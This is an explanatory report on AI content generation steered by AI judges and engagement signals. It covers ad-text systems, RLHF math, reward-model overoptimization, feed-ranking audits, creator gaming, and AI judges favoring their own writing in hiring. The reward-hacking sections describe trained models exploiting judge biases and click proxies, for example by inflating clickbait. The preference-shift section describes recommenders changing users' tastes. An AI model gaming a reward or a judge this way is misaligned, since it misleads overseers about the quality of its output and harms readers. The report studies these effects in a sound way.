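# AI content systems steered by AI judges and engagement data

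## How a loop without human judges works

Some AI systems write advertisements, headlines, posts or chat replies and improve them without anyone deciding whether the results are good. One AI model, the generator, writes candidates, and a second model scores them. The company running the system shows the high-scoring candidates to users, records engagement signals (clicks, email opens, reactions, replies and return visits), and uses them to change what the generator writes next. Companies mostly sum or average these signals over many people, and the aggregate does not show why any one person clicked.

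Before language models could write passable copy, news sites tested human-written headlines on live readers, and social media feeds ranked posts by predicted clicks. Language models then made it possible to produce and grade candidates at almost no cost. Systems that combine language models with engagement data are already in commercial use. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on click records to write advertising text. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), by engineers at Alibaba, describes a comparable system for a large shopping platform.

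Few published systems run without any people. Someone usually writes the criteria, labels some training data or approves the output, and much depends on which of these jobs people still do.

### Once round the loop

The cycle has five steps.

1. The generator writes several versions of the same item, say ten headlines for one article.
2. A scoring model ranks them. It may be an AI judge, a language model that compares each version with written criteria (research papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge"). Or it may be a reward model, which engineers have trained on past comparisons to predict which version will win.
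3. The system shows the top-ranked versions to users, usually at random, so that each version meets a similar audience.
4. It logs what the users do. The commonest measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the item appeared.
5. The log feeds the next round. Engineers can retrain the scoring model on it, retrain the generator on it, or simply paste past winners into the generator's instructions.

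*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. A language model drafts five variants of a human-written advertisement, and a reward model trained on earlier experiments ranks them. The language model then receives the ranking and drafts five more, and the reward model ranks all ten. Human reviewers check the best before launch. In the main experiment, 40 AI-refined advertisements ran against 10 human-written ones, and the best AI-refined advertisement drew 45.1 percent more engagement than the best human-written one. The advertisement with the highest reward-model score finished 43rd of 50. The ranking still worked as a coarse filter, since its top 30 included five of the six advertisements that beat the best human-written one, but finding the winner required testing with live users.

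### Paid raters and the Bradley-Terry formula

The loop adapts an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters supply the comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine replies to each prompt. In evaluations, the contractors also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked particular faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice. Any two contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

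People also drop out of the inner loop in RLHF once the reward model exists. The reward model still reflects their past ratings, but it isn't updated until someone collects a fresh batch. Those ratings came from contractors who read whole replies and answered a question about quality, whereas an engagement loop takes its labels from user behavior and asks no one about quality. One can object to the idea of quality the contractors applied, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that their method fits the language model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

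The mathematics is the same in both cases. A reward model gives each output a score s, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give each side an even chance of winning, a one-point lead gives the leader a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the actual winner of each recorded pair (formally, it minimizes the average of −log P(winner beats loser)).

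Pairwise comparisons suit click data because an advertisement shown to keen shoppers in December may get more clicks than a better one shown in March. Lee and colleagues therefore train only on comparisons between versions from the same experiment. But the formula doesn't account for how the winner was chosen. It produces a single number whether the winner was the reply a contractor ranked higher, the headline with more clicks or the text an AI judge picked.

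### Selection, training and testing

The simplest use of such a score is best-of-N selection: draw N candidates from the generator, score them all and keep the top one. The generator itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning goes further and alters the generator, raising the probability of whatever scored well. Unchecked, this drifts towards outputs unlike anything in the comparison data, where the reward model's scores may be little better than guesses. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, so that training maximizes

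score − β × log(new probability of the output / original probability of the output)

The logarithm, averaged over the new generator's outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β scales the penalty for moving, so a headline that the trained generator writes 100 times as often as the original did incurs a penalty of 4.6β. Best-of-N selection also moves the distribution, by log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. A related training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the generator directly on the winning and losing texts, with a similar restraint on drift.

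The comparisons often come from A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the version. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) gives an example from Upworthy, a US site that tested its headlines heavily. Of two headlines for the same article about the death penalty, one drew 19 clicks in 3,017 showings (0.63 percent) and the other 26 in 2,974 (0.87 percent). The second headline's click rate was 38 percent higher, but the difference was only seven clicks. Two equally attractive headlines would differ by at least this much in roughly one test out of four, so a single pair is weak evidence and training needs many pairs. *LOLA* (2024) uses Upworthy records from 17,618 tests, with 3.7 million clicks and 277 million showings, or about 3,600 showings per headline.

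A test can also be adaptive, sending more traffic during the run to the versions that are ahead. Lee and colleagues do this to limit how many people see weak versions. Either way, a well-run test establishes that a version caused more clicks, but not whether those clicks were worth having.

### Overoptimization

A click count or a judge's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the desired outcome. Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The machine-learning version is overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy so far that the desired outcome stops improving or gets worse.

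*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a generator with three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49 percent each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third is rare, at 2 percent, and has the lowest acceptability, 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its reward to 0.64. The reward therefore ranks the two common outputs correctly but places the worst output above both. Best-of-N selection draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. With one draw, the average acceptability is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because selection usually discards the mediocre output. With 20 it falls to 0.73, and with 100 it falls to 0.47, because the rare output is by then among the candidates nearly nine times in ten and is selected whenever it appears.

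Trained reward models produce the same rise and fall. Because human labels were too expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxies on its choices. As they optimized against a proxy, its score kept climbing while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score fitted the curve d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more data gave better results. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the large model's score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

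Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best attainable true score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by about 41 percent. Their theory also implies that the KL allowance should grow only with the logarithm of the data. An engagement loop has plenty of data, but its labels come from clicks, whereas the labels in these experiments came from the score that stood for true quality. More clicks make a reward model better at predicting clicks but do not narrow the gap between clicks and quality.

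An AI judge's scores also differ from true quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many outputs, but a bias towards long answers or flattery does not. Neither does self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to overrate its own writing. Training can keep reinforcing whatever a steady bias favors for as long as it runs.

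Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using an AI judge that marked which written criteria each answer met, and compared its marks with those of three stronger AI models. With a weak judge, the training score rose while the stronger models' score levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent of the criteria newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. The most common error was to credit a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. With a better judge, the medical figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

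Even then, the criteria were incomplete. Strong judges working from the criteria preferred the trained model, while strong judges without them preferred the original. Training had made the model's answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Using a better judge fixes errors in applying the criteria, but it doesn't make up for what the criteria omit.

In headlines, the symptom is clickbait, which is easy to spot. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that standard training on A/B click results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent. Training that also gave the generator tested hypotheses about why headlines attract readers reduced the clickbait, and human evaluators preferred its headlines by 38 percent to 31.5 percent. Those evaluators were outside the loop, and if the click-trained generator had been deployed directly, its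 click rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Where people can remain

A system can leave out human judges at the scoring step and still have people in any of these places:

- Writing the criteria. An AI judge needs instructions, and somebody has to decide whether they mention accuracy, taste or neither.
- Labelling training data. At ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, three annotators compared each pair of advertising videos to train an AI judge, and Bu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGen*, kept only the pairs on which all three agreed.
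- Choosing the reward weights, which fix how much a click counts against a judge's score. Someone always makes this choice, if only by accepting a default.
- Approving outputs before the public sees them, as Meta's reviewers do in the system that Lee and colleagues describe.
- Auditing results afterwards, by reading samples, surveying users or checking for harms that the A/B test did not measure.

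People who approve or audit outputs judge new ones for as long as they keep doing that work, but they can set criteria, labels and weights once and never revisit them. The generator then keeps changing while the standard stays the same, and the outputs that most need review are those nobody imagined when writing the standard. Approval is also limited by the approver's interests. An advertiser who approves an advertisement checks whether it suits the advertiser, which is different from checking whether it serves the reader.

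### What a click leaves out

Jiang and colleagues count the users themselves as the missing judges. They call each click or non-click a small piece of human feedback and treat their method as an extension of RLHF, with thousands of Facebook users "rating" every text. This view has some merit, because users are the people the content is for, there are far more of them than any company could hire as raters, and they are spending their own time.

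People click for different reasons. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to a post because it angers them, click an item to learn more about it, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. A reader clicks on a headline before seeing the article, so the click can express curiosity or hope but not an opinion of the article. Explicit ratings have similar problems. In the chatbot data behind *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common, so a model trained on these ratings could learn to reward pleasantries.

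In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question whether behaviour reveals preference. They describe a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. In their model, each person has an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever it appeals, and a reflective self, whose preferences they treat as the real ones. A platform that increases engagement may be pleasing the reflective self or handing more decisions to the impulsive one. Detailed behavioural data and A/B tests can look much the same in both cases, even if the platform wants its users to be happy. Some engaging content is more like salad, and refilling the bowl is then the right response, but consumption figures alone do not distinguish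 it from content that is like chips.

### Three headlines, worked through

In this invented example, an article has three candidate headlines and, unusually, someone has asked the people who clicked whether the article satisfied them.

| | Headline A | Headline B | Headline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| AI judge's score | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Clickers satisfied | 80% | 30% | 60% |
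| Satisfied clicks per 1,000 views | 16 | 9 | 14.4 |
| Click rate, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Judge's score, rescaled | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

Headline A is best for readers. In 1,000 views it draws 20 clicks, and 16 of those readers are glad they clicked. Headline B draws 30 clicks, but 21 of those readers are disappointed.

The loop can use only the first two rows. They are in different units, so the system rescales each to run from 0 for the lowest candidate to 1 for the highest, then adds them with a weight of w on clicks and 1 − w on the judge's score. A scores (1 − w)/3, B scores w, and C scores 0.4w + (1 − w), or 1 − 0.6w. B beats C when w is above 0.625, and C wins when w is below it. Bu and colleagues combine a click-trained score and an AI judge's score in this way for TikTok advertisements, with a weight of 0.6 on the click-trained score. In the invented case, that weight selects C, by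 0.64 to 0.60. A weight of 0.65 selects B instead, and satisfied clicks fall from 14.4 to 9 per 1,000 views.

The threshold also depends on which other headlines are in the pool. Suppose the generator adds a lurid fourth headline with a 5 percent click rate and a judge's score of 0.50. Its click rate is now the top of the scale, so B's rescaled click rate drops from 1 to 0.33 and C's from 0.4 to 0.13. The fourth headline wins when clicks carry more than about 54 percent of the weight.

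C beats A on both clicks and the judge's score, so no weighting of the two can put A first, and collecting more of either kind of data would only confirm this. Choosing A requires the information in the third row of the table, which comes from asking people, after they have read the article, whether it was worth the click.

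## What clicks reveal in engagement-ranked feeds

Recommender systems, which choose and order the posts in a social media feed, have optimized engagement for much longer than text generators have. Engagement is also easier to study in these systems because they only rank posts that other people have written. A researcher can compare two ways of ordering one person's feed and ask that person which posts were worth seeing. The headline example does not include answers of this kind.

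In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweeting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Such a system can rank tweets without anyone deciding whether they are good. People influence the ranking mainly when engineers choose what to predict and users choose whom to follow.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users to install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person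 followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, shuffled together. Some took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 usable responses.

The chronological feed is a demanding comparison because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed. A difference between the two therefore reflects the ranking and not only the person's choice of accounts.

| | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Effect (standard deviations) |
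|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets (0 to 4) | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| "Do you want tweets like this?", all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| "Do you want tweets like this?", political tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

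Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier, more partisan and more hostile, and they left participants feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected participants to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests whether its rankings bring people back. Participants did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

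The shifts are modest in absolute terms. The average tweet in either feed expressed very little anger. The standard deviation measures the spread between participants' averages, and for the author's anger it is only about 0.4 points on the five-point scale.

As the last two rows show, participants liked the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's overall, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's internal A/B tests had already shown that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. A company that looked only at time spent would therefore have counted the whole change as an improvement, even though people wanted the feed's political content less.

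Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, answer the questions about the tweets themselves, such as how angry the author seemed. Its answers showed the same overall pattern as the readers', so an AI judge with suitable instructions could have detected the extra anger. Only the readers said whether they wanted to see such tweets.

The audit covered only one period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. It measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade. A 2023 experiment by Guess and co-authors on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on users' general hostility to political opponents over periods of up to three months. But the audit may also understate the ranking's influence. If users have learned to write what the algorithm promotes, their tweets appear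 in the chronological feed too, and comparing the two feeds misses that part of the effect.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to simulate a third feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

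Hostility dropped mostly because participants removed tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed at about the same level. The new feed's effect on how people felt about either side did not differ significantly from the engagement feed's. Asking people what they want could therefore give them a calmer feed with fewer views they disagree with.

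The small pool of tweets may partly explain this drawback. Half the candidates came from the engagement ranking, so a participant who would have welcomed a civil tweet from the other side may not have had one to choose. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility. This sharply reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. But it added a value judgment that the users had not made, because the researchers decided that the less hostile of two equally liked tweets should rank higher.

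The direction of the bias may also depend on the groups involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Agan and co-authors, who defined groups by race or religion. That work found that engagement ranking on Facebook increased users' exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. People's preference for their own race may be largely a reflex that they disown when asked, whereas many people hold their political preferences deliberately.

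### Longer sessions, lower value

People can spend more time on something they value less. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who keeps eating chips while hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and they express this situation in two formulas.

The user looks at a stream of items. Each item is worth v to the user's reflective self while that self is interested, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. By staying on the platform, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. With probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, and the user then moves on to the next item whether or not the reflective self wants to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

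A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items, and each of those costs W. Adding them up gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1, and the platform starts with q = 0.9 and no moreishness. It can change its content in either of two ways.

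| | Starting point | More lasting interest | More moreish |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (continued interest) | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| p (moreishness) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Items per session | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Value to the user | 5 | 7 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14, but one raises the value of the visit from 5 to 7 and the other lowers it from 5 to 1. A platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart.

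If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, sessions get longer until p reaches five-sixths, when the average session is 15 items and the visit is worth nothing to the user. Past that point the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stays away, and engagement drops from its maximum to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". This is overoptimization with an unusually late warning, because engagement keeps rising until the user quits.

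Moreishness is not always bad in this model, because content that tempts the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the value of a visit increases from 5 to 6 and the average session grows from 10 items to 11. Beyond that, value falls while sessions continue to lengthen, to about 18.6 items at the point where the visit is again worth nothing. Longer sessions therefore accompany higher value only up to 11 items, and session length alone does not show where that peak is.

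A return visit shows only that the user expects a value of at least zero, even though in the model the reflective self decides whether to return. For example, the user with the 15-item sessions still comes back but gets no value from it.

A critic can object that the model assumes its conclusion by treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Someone who plans to read long essays and ends up watching football may be wrong about wanting to read the essays. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe such a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. This objection applies less to the audit than it would to a survey about general tastes, because participants judged particular tweets they had just read. They may still have given answers that made them look better.

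### When creators adapt

A ranking also affects what people write. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this with a game between creators who compete for a platform's recommendation. Each makes one post and chooses how much quality to put into it and how much "gaming", which covers clickbait, offensiveness and anything else that raises engagement while making the post worse for the reader. In the simplest version:

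- engagement = quality + gaming
- value to the reader = quality − gaming/t + α
- cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the reader's tolerance for gaming, α is the value of a post made with no effort, and γ, which is below 1, makes gaming easier than quality. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those worth at least zero to the reader, who would ignore anything worse. The creator of the recommended post receives 1.

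Suppose t and α are both 1 and gaming takes no effort. A post with 0.5 of quality and no gaming is worth 1.5 to the reader and has an engagement score of 0.5. If its creator adds 1.5 of gaming, the score rises to 2 and the reader's value falls to zero, but the reader still doesn't leave. To raise the score further without losing the reader, the creator has to improve the quality, which also allows more gaming.

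At equilibrium, when no creator gains by changing strategy alone, higher-quality posts also use more gaming tactics, such as clickbait headlines. A good post with a plain headline loses to a good post with a clickbait headline. Immorlica and colleagues prove the pattern for cases where all readers have the same tolerance for these tactics and the tactics take some effort.

For two creators and free gaming, the formulas give these averages:

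| The platform ranks by | Quality of the recommended post | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking rewards quality here just as much as ranking by quality would, but creators add gaming until it cancels the benefit to the reader. Random recommendations leave the reader better off than engagement ranking does, even though creators then put no effort into their posts. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all readers have the same tolerance for gaming and a no-effort post has positive value.

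Making gaming harder does not restore quality. If gaming takes half as much effort as quality instead of none, the average quality of the recommended post falls from 0.67 to about 0.14. Creators still need gaming to win, and they spend effort on it that would otherwise have gone into the post. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the work of discovering how to game them. That advice depends heavily on the model, and a platform could also penalize gaming in the score itself.

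When gaming is free and readers are alike, engagement ranking matches quality ranking in the quality of what people consume. But when readers fall into N groups with sufficiently different tolerance for gaming, each creator aims at one group and has less to gain from quality. In one such case, average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with two-thirds under quality ranking. Engagement ranking can also lower total engagement, so a platform that earns its money from engagement might do better by ranking on something else. But in a version of the model about watch time, with two groups whose tolerances are fairly close, readers do better under engagement ranking than under random choice.

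Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in the audit's tweets, measuring gaming by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. Anger and likes rose together, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one (1 would be a perfect match). This is weak support for the prediction because likes are themselves a form of engagement. The correlation may only mean that angry tweets attract likes, which could be true even if anger and quality were unrelated.

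The model also optimistically assumes that readers can tell what a post is worth before they consume it, and only the threat of losing them limits gaming. Immorlica and colleagues call the assumption a simplification. A person who reacts to a false story may never learn that it was false.

Some creators now use AI to supply posts of that kind. Michelle (2026), in *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month*, reports on a creator in Mississippi who uses AI to help write fictional Facebook posts meant to spark outrage, and who claims to earn more than $10,000 a month from them. According to Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program*, Meta pays creators for views and engagement even as AI-generated disinformation spreads, and corrections arrive after the creators have earned the money.

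The practice predates this year's models. 404 Media reported in 2024 on a Hindi-language video in which instructor Gyan Abhishek scrolled through AI-generated images of starving people and explained how to make money from them. "The Indian audience is very emotional," he told viewers, and advised them to set up similar pages and collect Facebook's performance bonus. One page in the video had 112,000 followers.

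This can work as a loop without a direct connection between the generator and Facebook's ranking algorithm, because the creator reads the engagement figures, asks the AI for more of whatever did well, and posts the result. The creator is involved in every round but is paid according to the reaction, whether or not the story is true.

### When the feed changes the user

Both models treat the user's tastes as fixed. But a recommender that learns over many sessions can also increase engagement by changing users' tastes so that they engage more. If a run of conspiracy videos makes someone easier to predict and more eager to watch, a system that maximizes long-run engagement will learn to show those videos, even if no engineer intended it.

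Carroll and co-authors explored this possibility with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They compared an ordinary recommender with one that was penalized for shifting its users' preferences, and scored both against several versions of what the users wanted.

| Scored by | Ordinary recommender | Penalized recommender |
|---|---|---|
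| Users' preferences after the shift | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender was clearly better when judged by the preferences users ended up with, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences they started with. An engagement log records only what users do at the time, so an A/B test between the two would favor the ordinary recommender. Its users might well agree if asked at the end.

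People's tastes also change for good reasons, and initial preferences are a poor standard for someone who has just discovered opera. The third row partly addresses this by allowing for changes that would have happened without any targeting, but it doesn't determine which changes are improvements. Because the results come from simulated users, they show only that the problem can occur and that a penalty can reduce it. They don't show how far real feeds change real preferences, which is hard to measure because platforms seldom have a record of what their users would have wanted otherwise.

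### The case for engagement data

Platforms rely on engagement partly because of cost. Users produce clicks as they use the product, while survey answers have to be bought. Milli and colleagues paid $10 for each completed survey, which covered about 18 different tweets, or more than 50 cents a tweet, and their budget ran out before they reached their target of 2,000 responses. No platform could buy an answer about every post for every user at that price.

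Engagement data also covers people who would never fill in a survey and posts that only a few hundred people will ever see. The audit's participants had to install an extension and spend half an hour answering questions, and about 77 percent of them were Democrats or leaned that way. Participants failed the attention checks in 296 of the 2,026 completed surveys, or roughly one in seven. Fatigue can also distort answers, as can a wish to appear more high-minded than one's reading habits suggest.

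People can manipulate an engagement signal entirely through honest clicks. The outrage posts from Mississippi, for example, did not need fake accounts if real readers were reacting to them. Faking engagement on a large scale is harder than filling in a few survey forms dishonestly, since it takes many accounts that behave like people, but this difficulty only protects against fake engagement.

In the audit, participants slightly preferred the engagement feed to the chronological feed across all tweets, even though the chronological feed was made up of accounts they had chosen to follow. Engagement therefore carries information about what people like. It was a poor guide for political tweets, which can hold people's attention even when they would rather not have seen them.

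Platforms can combine several signals. According to Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), the company ranks posts using predictions based on both users' behavior and their survey answers. A few thousand answers can train a model to predict how millions of other people would answer, which largely solves the problem of cost. The company then has to run new surveys as creators learn what raises their predicted scores. Milli and colleagues note that explicit statements of preference remain rare on real platforms, so engagement is still the main target. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that ranking by noisy quality ratings from a small share of users might be worthwhile, even for a platform that cares only about engagement.

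### Asking the feed in words

In October 2026, Meta gave Facebook users a more direct way to state their preferences by letting them add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Social Media Today reported that Meta had already let US users of Reels, its short-video feed, pick topics to see more or less of, but the new version accepts free text. *Facebook дозволить власними словами налаштувати стрічку й Reels* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Meta's announcement, adds that Facebook may ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". A language model interprets the reply, and the recommendations change within the same session.

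YouTube also lets users set up a "Custom Feed" with a written prompt, as Jagran's *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (2026) describes.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a typed request comes from the reflective self, because typing takes effort and a person has to stop scrolling to do it. The person can also make this judgment again at any time. They can use a request to say things that no click can express, for example that they enjoy cooking videos but are tired of the ones that end in an argument.

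But InternetUA reports that Facebook combines the text of the request with the tastes it already infers from a user's likes, comments, views and thousands of other signals. A user who asks for less political outrage and then lingers on the next outrageous post has sent the system two contradictory signals. Which one prevails depends on how much weight Meta's engineers gave each. If they set those weights by testing which version keeps people on Facebook longest, the request's influence will itself depend on engagement.

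## AI judges that prefer their own writing in hiring experiments

Clicks and reactions come from people, but the other score in the loop comes from an AI judge, and many AI judges favor text they wrote themselves. Hiring is a natural place to study this self-preference because applicants use language models to write their résumés and employers use language models, possibly the same ones, to screen them.

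Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written on LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, before language models came into wide use. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had nine language models write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the rest of the résumé. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

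Each model then judged pairs of summaries of the same person's career, presented in random order, and picked the stronger one. Each pair contained the model's own summary and either the human original or another model's summary. The instructions mentioned relevance, skills and experience but no particular job.

### How strongly the judges favored themselves

Xu and colleagues measure bias as how often a judge picks its own summary minus how often it picks the human one. A judge that picks its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the human one in the other 9 has a bias of 82 percentage points.

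Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to the human originals, by 26 to 98 points. After statistical controls for length, tone, grammar and closeness to the rest of the résumé, the gap was still 67 to 82 points for six models and was largest for GPT-4o. The smallest model, LLaMA 3.2-1B, showed no preference. Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B still chose their own summaries even when people thought the human one was better, though each person rated only 30 pairs.

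Part of the gap probably reflects a difference in information. The models wrote their summaries from the full résumé, but as judges they saw only the summaries. In one published example, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4o's mentions a degree, a second language and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. A recruiter who saw only the summaries might prefer GPT-4o's too. In another version of the experiment, the models were told to polish the original summary without adding anything. Most judges still preferred their own versions, but GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 points to about 49.

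The preference was much weaker when both summaries came from AI. With the same controls as before, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points and to LLaMA's by 15.5. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and LLaMA had no clear preference. When Xu and colleagues used people's ratings as the standard of quality, none of these differences was statistically significant. Much of the bias against human applicants may therefore be a preference for AI writing in general rather than the judge's own. Laurito and co-authors (2025) tested models on product descriptions, among other things, and also concluded that language models favor text written by language models.

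Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on applicants by simulating screening in 24 occupations, 30 times each. In each run, the judge received ten summaries, one human-written and one AI-written for each of five people, and picked four for interview. An unbiased judge would pick two of each on average. Across three judges, applicants who used the same model as the judge were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation included no summaries by other models, so it doesn't show whether applicants need the employer's model to get this advantage or whether any good model would do.

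In a real hiring process, a human interviewer would still judge the finalists in person, but would never meet the candidates the AI judge had already removed.

### Separating bias from quality

A judge may favor its own text because the text is better. In an example from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B seems to have slightly underrated its own answers. It preferred them to those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3 percent of cases, while a panel of three other AI models preferred them in 54.5 percent. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50 percent, so comparing Qwen's judgments with Llama's alone would have suggested mild favoritism instead.

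Chen and colleagues call the panel's verdict the "gold" judgment. Their DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the judge's preference for its own answers minus the panel's preference for the same answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge's bias b adds to the true quality gap g between the two answers:

DBG = average of [P(g + b) − P(g)], where P(x) is the chance that an answer leading by x points wins

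If the two answers are equally good, a bias of one point raises the judge's preference for its own answer from 50 to 73 percent, so the DBG score is 23 percentage points. If the judge's answer is three points better, the same bias raises the preference from 95 to 98 percent, and the score is only 3 percentage points. DBG scores are therefore hard to compare between pairs of models with very different gaps in quality.

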